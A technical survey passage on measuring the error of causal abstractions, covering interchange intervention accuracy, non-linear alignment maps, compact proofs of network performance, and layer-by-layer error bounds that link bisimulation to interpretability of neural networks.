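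The simulation therefore contains a model that is almost perfect at the high level but wrong by more than 0.4 when its output is mapped back to the low level. This doesn't contradict the bound with the factor 1.18, because consistency limits errors only in events that the high-level variables describe. In the last column, however, the model tuned for consistency gets the effect of smoking on accidents almost exactly right, while the other model makes it about three times too large. This could be a coincidence, since there are only three candidate mechanisms. Still, consistency would have been the better measure for someone who wants to know how much smoking changes the risk, even though it seemed worse for this task.

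### Matching mechanisms one by one

In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) give conditions under which checking a model piece by piece is enough. They compare mechanisms, the rules by which each variable depends on its direct causes, or parents. Each high-level variable X corresponds to a cluster of low-level variables. The low-level model must contain a process that produces X's cluster from the clusters of X's parents. Abstracting the process's output must give the same result as abstracting its input and then applying X's high-level mechanism.

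In models with random mechanisms, the low-level graph must also meet a condition. Each high-level variable X has a set of low-level variables, made up of X's cluster and every variable with a path to that cluster that does not pass through the clusters of X's parents. The sets for different high-level variables must not overlap.

This condition excludes the failures along a path. The copied coin X reaches Z without passing through Y, so X belongs to the collections of both X and Z. The hidden coin U belongs to the collections of both Y and Z. In the example with two coins, W₁ and W₂ both belong to Y's collection if the high-level graph has no arrows into Y. If the graph has these arrows, comparing the mechanisms reveals the mismatch instead.

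Lorenz and Tull prove that an exact constructive abstraction extends to the level of mechanisms exactly when its clusters satisfy the condition on the graph. Conversely, if the mechanisms match and the clusters meet this condition, the models agree under every intervention on the high-level variables. Exact matches of single mechanisms therefore combine along paths and for joint interventions, so nobody has to test the interventions separately.

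Some exact abstractions fail this stricter test. In one of Lorenz and Tull's examples, a high-level variable Y has no parents, although another variable X influences Y's low-level cluster. The abstraction map removes this influence, so every intervention gives the right result, but no low-level process produces Y's cluster without X as an input. In another example, a variable W affects X and Y through a variable Z that the high-level model omits. If Z is random, it is a common cause and can correlate X and Y in a way that two separate mechanisms cannot reproduce. This can't happen if Z is a deterministic function of W, and a weaker condition on the graph is then enough. Adding Z to W's cluster also solves the problem.

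Lorenz and Tull point out that Beckers and Halpern's main examples satisfy the stricter test, but leave open whether most useful abstractions do.

Their results cover only exact matches, and they name approximate abstraction as future work. For the Jensen–Shannon distance, the proof for the plain chain suggests an extension. Suppose the clusters satisfy the condition for random mechanisms, and let eᵢ be the largest error of mechanism i over all low-level values of its parents. Starting from the low-level model, we can replace its processes with high-level mechanisms one at a time, from the last effect back to the first cause. Each replacement changes the distribution over the high-level variables by at most eᵢ, because the other steps stay the same and further processing never increases the distance. The total error under any intervention is then at most the sum of the eᵢ over the mechanisms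 it leaves in place.

For 20 mechanisms with an error of 0.01 each, the sum is 0.2, and the probability of any event about the high-level variables changes by at most 0.24. The bound requires each mechanism to be accurate for all values of its parents, including values that rarely or never occur. With a Kantorovich distance, the modeler must also multiply each error by the largest factor by which later high-level mechanisms can amplify it.

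## Error measures for causal abstractions of neural networks, 2021 to 2026

A trained neural network is a causal model whose equations a researcher can read in full. She can also set any neuron to any value and rerun the rest of the network. The high-level model is unknown, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, look for a short algorithm that matches the network's computation and for the neurons that hold the algorithm's variables.

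### Testing an algorithm by swapping activations

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) illustrate the usual test in *Causal Abstraction* with a task about two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if the shapes match in both the first pair and the last pair, or in neither. An obvious algorithm computes Y₁ (whether the first pair matches) and Y₂ (whether the last pair matches), then checks whether they are equal.

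Suppose a researcher thinks that four neurons hold Y₁. She runs the network on a base input (such as triangle, triangle, triangle, square), for which the answer is "false". She also runs it on a source input (such as square, triangle, triangle, triangle) and records the four neurons' values, called activations. Then she runs the base input again with the source's activations in those neurons. In the algorithm, the same swap changes Y₁ to false, so Y₁ equals Y₂ and the answer becomes "true". If the neurons hold Y₁, the network's answer should change too.

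The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of tested swaps for which the two answers agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\Pr_{(b,s)}\big[N(b;\,H\leftarrow H(s)) = A(b;\,V\leftarrow V(s))\big].$$

N is the network, A the algorithm, H the chosen neurons, V the variable, b the base input and s the source input. When b and s are the same, the swap changes nothing, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on those pairs equals the network's ordinary accuracy.

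A network can give the right answer for every input and still be wrong on some swaps. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with four inputs and two high-level variables. The network is right on all four inputs but wrong on 6 of the 32 possible swaps, so its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 81.25 percent.

Often no group of neurons encodes one variable separately from the others. Suppose two neurons have the values V + W and V − W. A base input with V = 1 and W = 0 gives (1, 1), and a source input with V = 0 and W = 1 gives (1, −1). Copying the first neuron from the source changes nothing. But if we copy the sum of the two neurons from the source, keep their difference from the base, and convert back, we get (0, 0), which has the source's V and the base's W. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) search for such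 coordinates automatically in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. Their method leaves the network unchanged and trains an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the activations without changing distances. The matrix is trained so that the network's output after a swap in the new coordinates matches the algorithm's as often as possible.

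### Distance, distribution and statistic

*Causal Abstraction* treats the IIA as one case of a general error measure:

$$\mathbb{S}_{i\sim\mathbb{P}}\Big[\mathrm{Sim}\big(\tau(M_L(i)),\,M_H(\omega(i))\big)\Big].$$

To use it, a researcher chooses three things: a distance or similarity Sim between high-level states, a probability distribution ℙ over interventions, and a statistic 𝕊 that turns the results into one number. For the IIA, Sim is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 otherwise, and 𝕊 is the mean. Beckers and colleagues' worst-case error uses a distance for Sim and the maximum for 𝕊.

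The three choices can produce very different assessments of the same abstraction. In an example from the paper, the detailed model adds two whole numbers, while the simple model rounds both down to multiples of ten before adding them. The simple model's sum is 10 less than the rounded-down true sum when the last digits add up to 10 or more, and equal to it otherwise. If all pairs of last digits are equally likely, the simple model is wrong in 45 percent of cases.

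| Comparison | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gap | Mean | 4.5 |
| Size of the gap | Maximum | 10 |
| Size of the gap | Median | 0 |
| Whether the answers agree | Mean | 55% |

The distribution of the numbers matters just as much. The simple model is always right if every number ends in a digit from 0 to 4, and always wrong if every number ends in a digit from 5 to 9.

Failure rates can add across levels. Suppose an algorithm fails to match a network on 2 percent of swaps, and a coarser algorithm fails to match the first one on 3 percent. The network and the coarser algorithm can disagree on a swap only if at least one of the two comparisons fails, so the coarser algorithm fails to match the network on at most 5 percent of swaps. As with other averages, this requires the coarser algorithm's swaps to correspond to those in the first test and occur with the same frequencies.

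IIA is still common. *PLOT* (2026) uses it to judge where a network holds a variable, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) uses it with orthogonal maps to study how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) instead calls an interpretation η-faithful if its output is less than η from the output of the circuit it explains.

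### What an accuracy of 98 percent can hide

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can be high even when the chosen neurons have no effect on the output. For example, an algorithm might raise an alarm when a text contains a certain warning, as 1 percent of texts do, and record in a variable V whether the warning is there. If a researcher matches V to such neurons in a network that raises the alarm correctly for every text, swapping in their values from a source text changes nothing, and the network still gives the correct answer for the base text. The algorithm gives the answer for the source text, because V now has the source's value. These answers differ only if exactly one of the two texts contains the warning, which has probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2 percent. The IIA is therefore about 98 percent, although every swap that should have changed the output failed.

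The researcher can expose this by choosing texts so that half contain the warning. IIA then drops to 50 percent. However, *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory of causal abstraction does not specify which interventions to test.

The same problem arises when the neurons are the right ones but the algorithm is wrong for a rare kind of input. If the IIA is 98 percent and no swap is more than r times as common in use as in the test, the algorithm's predictions fail at most 2r percent of the time in use. For r = 5 the limit is 10 percent, and for r = 50 it is 100 percent, which guarantees nothing. Someone who picks only inputs of the rare kind can make the algorithm's prediction fail every time.

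If 1,000 random swaps all succeed, the researcher can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 0.3 percent, but only for swaps drawn in the same way. If the algorithm has several variables, she needs to swap them together as well as separately, because a joint swap can fail even when every single swap succeeds.

### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

Orthogonal matrices are only one way to find coordinates for a swap. In general, an alignment map φ is any invertible function on a layer's activations. The researcher applies φ, swaps some of the resulting coordinates and applies φ⁻¹ to return to activations. The definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task passes every swap on any network that meets five conditions:

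- It is possible to list all inputs one after another, as with finite texts.
- In every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- In every layer, each possible output has activations that lead to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give every variable its own coordinate and leave at least one free in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof builds φ layer by layer. Because a layer's activations identify the input, φ can compute V from them, store it in one coordinate and keep the other information in the free ones. A swap then combines the source's V with the base's other information. If no input produces this combination, φ⁻¹ can send it to any unused activations. The third condition ensures that some activations lead to the answer the algorithm predicts, and the proof uses those. In effect, φ runs the algorithm, and the rest of the network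 only turns the result into an output. The fifth condition is necessary because a swap between identical inputs changes nothing, so the network's usual answer must already be right.

Beckers and Halpern's rule for translating interventions doesn't prevent this, because an unrestricted φ lets a modeler hide a mismatch in τ itself.

The theorem only shows that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train such maps. They used a version of the equality task with vectors in place of shapes, and a network with three layers of 16 neurons that solved it almost perfectly. With non-linear maps, the IIA for an algorithm that computes both equalities was close to its maximum in all three layers. With linear maps, it fell substantially in the third layer, so a researcher who tried only linear maps might conclude that the network no longer holds these variables there in a usable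 form.

An algorithm that copies the first vector and then computes the answer did not fit in practice, staying at about 50 percent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suggest that their non-linear map was too small for this algorithm.

They also tested untrained networks with random weights. On the equality task, the most complex map reached an IIA above 80 percent. On a language task, it reached 100 percent for untrained Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In this task, a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", which the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's only variable records the order in which the names appear.

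The theorem does not cover these untrained models, because they can't solve the task. Their high scores come from training φ. Swaps in which the base and source are the same input would expose this, because they leave the output unchanged however powerful the map is, so the model gives its usual, often wrong, answer. Random samples of swaps contain very few such pairs. An IIA well above the network's ordinary accuracy is therefore a warning that the score may come from training φ.

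### Restricting the map

Linear maps gave more plausible results in the language experiment. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer non-linear map had nearly perfect IIA throughout training, even before that point. The linear map's IIA, by contrast, rose roughly along with the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues see this as intuitive support for linear maps but say they cannot justify the intuition formally. A linear map's IIA sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so the map may also have learned part of the task.

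*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) replies to the theorem directly. It connects the choice of map to which operations on a network can serve as evidence that the network implements an algorithm. It also notes that researchers had found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in small recurrent networks that repeat sequences, but not yet in a pretrained language model.

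Part of this disagreement is about what "linear" means. Some language models represent the days of the week on a circle. Sutter and colleagues count this as a non-linear representation, while the reply cites work by the same researchers as evidence of linear features with several dimensions. The second description is enough for a swap, because a circle lies in a plane. An orthogonal map can isolate that plane, and the researcher can then swap both of its coordinates together.

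*Causal Abstraction* argues against building linearity into the theory, because networks might use other representations, and treats the right choice of map as an empirical question. The theorem shows that with this flexibility, the IIA alone can't answer that question, because a sufficiently powerful map can always raise the IIA.

Testing on new kinds of input helps. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map's IIA was low. An ordinary held-out test set was not enough, since the maps that fitted untrained models also did well on new examples with familiar names. Researchers faced a similar problem with probes, small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn to compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the network. Proposed remedies included comparing probes on tasks that only memorization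 can solve and reporting accuracy together with the probe's complexity, but none became the accepted solution.

### Turning explanations into proofs

Another approach judges an explanation by whether it helps prove a lower bound on the network's performance. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), each proof combines a program that calculates a number from the network's weights with a mathematical argument that this number can never exceed the network's true accuracy. A good explanation should make the program faster without making the number much too low. An untrained network can't get a high bound, however elaborate the explanation, because its true accuracy is low.

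Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer with one attention head, which takes a weighted average of information about the four numbers. The networks gave larger numbers much more weight and copied the number with the most weight to the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplied its weight by about 3.4. Their average accuracy was 99.92 percent.

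The simplest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, almost 17 million. A much shorter one uses the structure of the attention head. If the network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the inputs that mix them. The computation this proof requires grows with the cube of the size of the number range. Even shorter "sub-cubic" proofs need more of the explanation. Where the explanation leaves values unspecified, the proof uses those that would reduce accuracy most.

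| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified direct path | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
| Sub-cubic, both simplified | 2²¹ | 61.0% |

The direct path carries information from the last number to the output without passing through the attention head. The last four rows are for proofs that approximate one or two components. Simplifying attention lowers the bound by 2.7 percentage points, and simplifying the direct path lowers it by 6.9. Simplifying both lowers it by 9.2, close to the sum of 9.6, so the losses nearly add. These figures are changes in the proved bounds, not in the networks' actual accuracy.

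The bounds are averages, like the IIA, so a network with a proved accuracy of 95.3 percent could still fail on every input in some group that makes up 4.7 percent of the total. Unlike a sample of swaps, the proof covers every input and leaves no statistical uncertainty. Gross and colleagues bounded average accuracy over equally likely inputs, but their method also works for other distributions and measures of performance.

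### Why small errors compound

A short proof often bounds two parts of a network separately, which can combine worst cases that never occur together. Suppose one part contributes y to a score and another contributes −y, where y lies between 0 and 10. The total is always 0, but the parts' separate minimums are 0 and −10, so adding them gives a lower bound of −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the predictable part of one term into the other before bounding them. Without this step, the average bound of the sub-cubic proof falls from 70.2 to 34.9 percent.

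They had less success with errors that have no known structure. The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. Its dominant pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores, has a strength of about 7,800, and the next strongest pattern has a strength of about 13, so replacing the table with its dominant pattern causes little error. But computing the table takes many operations, so a shorter proof would simplify each of the four matrices before multiplying them.

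For illustration, suppose each simplification has an error of 10 percent. In the worst case, the errors reinforce each other and the product is wrong by

$$1.1^4-1\approx 46\%.$$

For a pattern of strength 7,800, the worst-case error is about 3,600, but the real remainder is 13. In the actual networks, the worst-case error was also orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the accuracy bound derived from it was useless.

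The real errors mostly don't reinforce each other, but Gross and colleagues found no short explanation of why. They speculate that often there is none, and that carrying out the full calculation may be the only way to find out how such errors combine. They suggest that heuristic estimates of typical errors could replace worst-case proofs, though these estimates would not be guarantees. For example, a hundred independent errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, compared with 1 in the worst case.

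Better explanations can still improve the bounds. Among proofs of the same length, bounds tended to be higher for networks whose attention scores were closer to a single pattern. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to compare explanations of networks trained on another mathematical task. Their explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs than earlier explanations did. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for assessing the accuracy and simplicity of explanations found by other means.

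### Errors from layer to layer in language models

Gross and colleagues had to write their proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this for deeper networks. A crosscoder is a trained model that describes the activations in many layers with one list u of feature strengths. Each layer l has a matrix D_l that turns the list into approximate activations D_l u. Let a_l be the real activations, f_l the function that layer l computes and K_l its Lipschitz constant. The error then satisfies

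$$\|a_l-D_lu\|\le K_l\,\|a_{l-1}-D_{l-1}u\|+\|f_l(D_{l-1}u)-D_lu\|.$$

The last term is the local error of layer l, so this is the earlier bound Le₁ + e₂ applied at every layer. For the language models in the paper, the bound is informative within a single feedforward layer but not for the whole model.

Interactions between features cause part of the local error. Suppose two features contribute 3 and −2 to a neuron that replaces negative values with 0. Together they give 1, but the larger feature alone would give 3. The paper's bound counts all contributions except the largest as possible error. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the largest feature made up only 30 percent of the total contribution on average. Penalizing interactions during the crosscoder's training raised this share to 60 percent with almost no increase in the error in reconstructing activations,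 and to 80 percent with about 20 percent more error.

The paper also measures how well the model predicts text when a layer's reconstruction replaces its real activations. A score of 1 means the predictions are as good as before, and 0 means they are as bad as if the layer's output were zero. The score fell from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last. The experiment replaced one layer at a time, so this decline doesn't show errors accumulating from one replacement to the next. The scores also don't determine the effect of replacing several layers together, since the errors could cancel or amplify each other.

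Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use guarantees for each layer instead of averages. The interpretable replacements they study are sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of active features, and transcoders, which imitate its feedforward part. A replacement is δ-equivalent to the original on a set of activations if their outputs never differ by more than δ in any coordinate. A verification tool computes an upper bound on the largest difference, much as in Xiang and Shao's comparison of whole networks, and a search for inputs that produce large differences gives a lower bound.

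For GPT-2, both limits rose in later layers. The growing gap therefore comes at least partly from the replacements, not just from a weakness of the verification tool. Training one autoencoder to reduce the verified error lowered the upper limit by about 90 percent.

However, a small error does not guarantee a stable explanation. Even after this training, Ladner and Althoff could prove that only two or three of the 20 most active features would remain among the top 20 under synonym substitutions. GPT-2 itself may be part of the reason, since it changed its predicted next word for 21 percent of the paraphrases that altered only one word.

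The guarantees do not yet combine into one for the whole model. Ladner and Althoff propose verifying each block on a box of possible activations, then checking that all its outputs lie inside the next block's box, which would avoid multiplying Lipschitz constants. For the autoencoder in layer 6 of GPT-2, the box they could verify was about five times too small. Their plan also tracks the original model's activations, so to cover a model in which every block has been replaced, each box would have to be enlarged to allow for errors from earlier replacements.

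## One layered system measured both ways

Guarantees for single layers are of limited use until we know how the layers' errors combine. Program verification and causal abstraction both have tools for working this out, and a layered network is simple enough that we can apply both and compare the results. No published work seems to do this, so the derivations below are this report's own, although they rely on steps that both fields already use.

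### A network as a Markov chain

Suppose a network has n layers, and let $f_k$ be the function that computes the state of layer k from the state of layer k − 1. Layer 0 is the input. If a layer is random, $f_k(x)$ is a probability distribution. The network is a Markov chain in which each state is a layer number and the activations in that layer. Every step moves the chain one layer forward, and it stops at layer n.

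The high-level model is another chain with n steps, $g_1,\dots,g_n$. For each layer, a surjective map $\tau_k$ translates the network's activations into values of the high-level variables. The local error of layer k is

$$e_k=\max_x\; d\big(\tau_k(f_k(x)),\; g_k(\tau_{k-1}(x))\big).$$

This is the abstraction error of a square that is one layer wide. If d is the total variation distance, the error is also a tolerance of the kind used in verification. We can put both chains side by side, relate every network state to its translation, and label each final state with the answer it stands for. This relation is an ε-bisimulation exactly when every local error is at most ε. In an ε-bisimulation, for every set Y of high-level states, the probability that the high-level chain moves into Y differs by at most ε from the probability that the network moves to a state that $\tau_k$ translates into Y.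 The largest such difference is the total variation distance in the definition of $e_k$.

Take three layers with local errors of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01. The relation is a 0.02-bisimulation, so by the bound for properties with a deadline, the probability of any answer differs by at most 1 − 0.98³, or 0.059. Keeping the layers' errors separate gives a tighter bound. At layer k, a coupling keeps the two chains on related states with probability at least $1-e_k$, so the difference is at most

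$$1-0.99\times0.98\times0.99\approx 0.0395,$$

slightly less than the sum of the errors, 0.04.

The same coupling shows that the undiscounted bisimulation distance between an input and its translation is at most 0.0395. This distance can be much larger than the difference in the final answers. Suppose one chain tosses a fair coin in layer 2 and outputs the result in layer 3, while the other tosses the coin only in layer 3. Their answers have the same distribution, but the bisimulation distance is 1/2, because after layer 2 the first chain's answer is fixed while the second's is still random.

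A network with n layers stops after n steps, so a tiny error can't grow until it is certain, as it did in the leaking loop. The problem returns when a system uses its own output as its next input, as language models do with every word they generate. If the error bound is 0.04 per word, the bound for 100 words is 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 0.98.

### Interventions as actions

To include interventions, we turn the chain into a Markov decision process. Before each step, an action can overwrite some variables in the current layer or leave them alone. A bisimulation must match the two systems under every action, so each intervention may seem to need its own local error.

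Worst-case local errors already cover these actions, because overwriting part of a layer moves the chain to another state of the same layer, and the maximum in $e_k$ is taken over every state of that layer. The only extra requirement is that overwriting neurons and then translating gives the same result as translating and then overwriting the matching high-level variables. Constructive maps meet it if each cluster lies within one layer and the new neuron values translate to the new high-level value.

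Bisimulation compares all states, including those that a system never reaches by itself, while causal abstraction compares the results of interventions. In a layered network the two requirements are nearly the same, because an intervention can put a layer into any state. They differ for interventions that change how a layer computes, such as edits to its weights. Local errors measured before such a change give no information about the new layer.

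### Work that joins the two vocabularies

Chakraborty, Caulfield and Pym (2025), in *Causality and Decision-making*, define a bisimulation that includes interventions of this more general kind. Each component of their systems has a rule that determines its next behavior from its current behavior and that of certain other components. An intervention permanently replaces some of these rules. Fixing a variable is the special case in which the new rule always gives the same value.

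The main example is a web application with five services, including a user database, a profile service and a front end that shows pages to users. Suppose a database error has made the front end fail. The logic can express whether an intervention guarantees recovery. Repairing the database and serving saved copies of pages both do, at costs of 10 and 5 respectively. Letting the profile service return outdated data costs only 2 but doesn't guarantee recovery, so serving saved pages is the best choice.

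Two systems are bisimilar under intervention if they meet three conditions:

- The same basic statements hold in both.
- Each system can match every step of the other.
- For every intervention on one system, there is an intervention on the other after which the two are again bisimilar under intervention.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that such systems satisfy the same formulas, including those stating that some intervention leads to a given outcome. The converse holds for systems with finitely many components and behaviors, if we leave out formulas that split a system into parts.

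The last condition is weak because any intervention on the other system can count as a match. Suppose a switch and a lamp are both on. In the first system, the lamp follows the switch. In the second, the lamp's rule could depend on the switch but always keeps the lamp on. Turning off the switch therefore turns off the lamp only in the first system. The two systems are still bisimilar under intervention, because replacing the rules of both the switch and the lamp in the second system can match this action. Beckers and Halpern found the same weakness in exact transformations, where the modeler could choose the translation ω freely. To rule out such matches, the definition would have to fix in advance which interventions correspond.

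The definition is also exact, with no probabilities or distances, so it can't describe a small mismatch. Chakraborty and colleagues list probabilistic reasoning as future work.

Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, allows approximate matches but uses "simulation" differently from verification, where one system simulates another by following its moves step by step. In Simmons's causal abstractive simulation, an observer has a causal model of something, such as a coin, describes it to a simulator, such as a language model, and interprets the output through a map τ. The simulation is exact if the interpreted outputs have the distribution that the observer's model predicts. It is approximate if the distance between the two distributions is below some ε. Simmons leaves the choice of distance open.

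In the example, the observer wants a fair coin and uses one of three prompts with equal probability: "flip a coin", "toss a coin" or "simulate a coin". The language model assigns a probability of 0.51 to "Heads" and 0.49 to "Tails". If the program samples from these probabilities, the total variation error is 0.01. If it always outputs the more likely word, "Heads", the error is 0.5.

Because the definition pools the outputs from all prompts, errors can cancel. A model that always answers "Heads" to "flip a coin", always answers "Tails" to "toss a coin", and gives each answer half the time for the third prompt would count as an exact simulation. The formula also pools inputs that represent different interventions, so errors can cancel across interventions too, although Simmons leaves interventions out of the example. A causal abstraction error avoids this second kind of cancellation by comparing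 the models separately for each intervention.

In reinforcement learning, *Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation* (2025) uses a bisimulation distance to group observations into "causal states" and bounds the resulting difference in value. One of its results assumes that two observations share a causal state exactly when their distance is at most 2ε. This assumption can hold only if the groups are well separated, because sharing a state is transitive and being within 2ε of each other need not be. The paper's bound covers expected rewards, not the effects of setting individual variables.

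### Replacing one layer at a time

To bound the error of a whole network, we build a series of hybrid models. The hybrid $H_k$ runs the first k layers of the real network, translates the result, and runs the remaining layers of the high-level model:

$$H_k = g_n\circ\cdots\circ g_{k+1}\circ\tau_k\circ f_k\circ\cdots\circ f_1.$$

$H_n$ is the real network followed by a translation, and $H_0$ is the high-level model applied to the translated input. The hybrids $H_k$ and $H_{k-1}$ differ only at layer k, where they receive the same real state and produce results at most $e_k$ apart. The later high-level layers can stretch this gap by at most the product of their Lipschitz constants $L_j$. Adding up the gaps gives

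$$d(H_n,H_0)\;\le\;\sum_{k=1}^{n} e_k\,L_{k+1}L_{k+2}\cdots L_n.$$

In total variation every constant is at most 1, so worst-case local errors add. Rischel and Weichwald prove the same for the Jensen–Shannon distance. With a Kantorovich distance, the constants of the later layers matter.

Suppose the local errors are again 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01, and the high-level layers 2 and 3 each have Lipschitz constant 3:

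| Layer | Local error | Contribution in total variation | Contribution in Kantorovich distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 × 3 × 3 = 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total | | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The Kantorovich bound is exact for some systems. If the high-level layers 2 and 3 triple their input and each real layer adds its local error to the correct result, the final output is too high by exactly 0.16.

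The two columns measure different things, so the smaller total does not make total variation the better choice. An error of 0.01 in total variation means the probability of some event is off by 0.01, while in Kantorovich distance it can mean a number is off by 0.01. If the layers are deterministic, each layer's worst-case total variation error is 0 or 1, so a single wrong state makes the bound useless. The Kantorovich bound is still informative if the mistakes are small and later layers don't amplify them too much.

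An intervention can also remove errors. Setting the entire state of layer 1 removes that layer's error and lowers the Kantorovich bound to 0.07. Setting the entire state of layer 2 lowers the bound to 0.01. Setting only some of a layer's variables lets earlier errors pass through the others.

The earlier bound for two layers, Le₁ + e₂, used the Lipschitz constant of the real second layer. That bound requires feeding the first replacement's output into the real network, which is impossible if the high-level variables don't determine a network state. The order used here avoids this problem and uses the simpler model's Lipschitz constants.

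The neuron-merging method of Prabhakar allows the other order, because one can copy the value of a merged neuron to all the neurons it replaced. For ReLU layers, the largest total of absolute incoming weights of any neuron bounds the Lipschitz constant, if we measure errors by the largest difference in any neuron. In the earlier example with six layers of 50 neurons, Prabhakar's bound was about 2,900. If no neuron's absolute incoming weights total more than 1.2, the bound falls to

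$$0.026\times\frac{1.2^6-1}{1.2-1}\approx 0.26.$$

Small local errors guarantee a small final error, but the final error can also be small when local errors are large. Suppose one layer adds 5 to the value that the high-level model predicts and the next layer subtracts 5. The outputs agree, although the intermediate variable is always off by 5. Méloux and colleagues point out that interchange intervention accuracy can miss such mistakes because it compares only outputs.

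### Skip connections

Many networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's values directly to later layers. Suppose layer 1 computes h from the input x, and layer 2 outputs h + x. Knowing h is not enough to predict the output, so the Markov chain's state after layer 1 must be the pair (h, x). The high-level variable for this state must represent everything in the pair that affects later layers. If we treat h as the whole state, errors can fail to add, just as they did when X affected Z without passing through Y.

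In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream, so the state is the whole stream. A researcher who thinks a few directions in the stream hold a variable can represent the rest of the stream with a second variable or leave it out of the high-level model. If she leaves it out, any influence it has on the result counts as local error.

Skip connections also affect the Lipschitz constants. Without them, two layers that each halve differences reduce an early error of 0.01 to 0.0025. If a skip connection copies the faulty value past both layers, the error is still 0.01. A high-level layer that adds its result to its input can have a constant as large as 1 + L, where L is the constant of the part that computes that result. Twenty such layers with L = 0.1 could multiply an error by 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7.

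### Averages on ordinary runs

In the comparison of $H_k$ with $H_{k-1}$, the state that enters layer k always comes from the real network. A researcher can therefore run the network on ordinary inputs, record the states, and measure the average gap $\bar e_k$ at each layer. The same argument then bounds the average difference between the outputs:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big[d(H_n(x),H_0(x))\big]\;\le\;\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bar e_k\,L_{k+1}\cdots L_n.$$

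For deterministic layers with discrete variables, a layer's average error is the fraction of ordinary inputs on which the high-level model mispredicts it. If these errors are 1, 2 and 1 percent for layers 1, 2 and 3, the final answers disagree on at most 4 percent of those inputs. Each layer's worst-case total variation error would be 1, which would make the bound vacuous.

However, this bound covers only ordinary runs. In the earlier task with two pairs of shapes, Y₁ and Y₂ record whether each pair matches, and the answer is "true" if Y₁ = Y₂. Suppose that in every ordinary input, either both pairs match or neither does. A final layer that ignores Y₁ and Y₂ and always outputs "true" then has an average local error of zero. But if someone changes Y₁ alone, the algorithm predicts "false" while the network still outputs "true".

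To bound behavior under an intervention, the researcher must measure the average errors on the states that the intervention produces. An intervention in layer k doesn't affect earlier layers, so she needs to remeasure only the later ones. If the intervention makes no state more than r times as common as on ordinary runs, she can instead multiply the old averages for the later layers by r. Multiplying by r doesn't help in the shapes example, because states in which Y₁ and Y₂ differ never occur on ordinary runs.

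The same distinction exists in reinforcement learning. *Bisimulation metric for Model Predictive Control* (2024) describes Pablo Samuel Castro's on-policy bisimulation metric, which compares states under one fixed policy, whereas the distance of Ferns and colleagues compares them under every action. Two states can be at distance 0 under a policy and still differ greatly under an action that the policy never takes.

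Average errors are easier to estimate than worst-case errors, but a rare fault takes many tests to find. If a fault occurs in a fraction p of interventions, about 3/p random interventions give a 95 percent chance of triggering it. Méloux and colleagues tested this on transformers with weights that exactly implement a program for ranking the numbers in a list. Their faulty explanation was wrong only when the first number was the smallest, which is true of a fraction 1/ℓ of lists of length ℓ. As expected, the number of interventions needed to detect the fault grew in proportion to ℓ. They conclude that this number depends on how rare the fault is, not on the depth or width of the network.

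### One matching for every intervention

In 2019, Beckers and colleagues defined an error for causal models with random contexts by averaging over those contexts. Rischel and Weichwald say this approach uses a Kantorovich distance where their own uses the Jensen–Shannon distance. The two quantities are closely related but not equal.

Fix a matching $\tau_U$ and an intervention i. If we draw a low-level context u at random, we get a pair of high-level states: the translated low-level result $\tau(M_L(u,i))$ and the prediction $M_H(\tau_U(u),\omega(i))$. Since $\tau_U$ turns the low-level probabilities of contexts into the high-level ones, this random pair is a coupling of the two outcome distributions. Its average distance therefore can't be smaller than the Kantorovich distance, which uses the best coupling. This is true for every intervention and every matching, so

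$$d_\tau(M_L,M_H)\;\ge\;\max_i\,K\big(\tau(P_L^{\,i}),\,P_H^{\,\omega(i)}\big).$$

On the right, each intervention may have its own coupling. On the left, one matching of contexts must serve all interventions.

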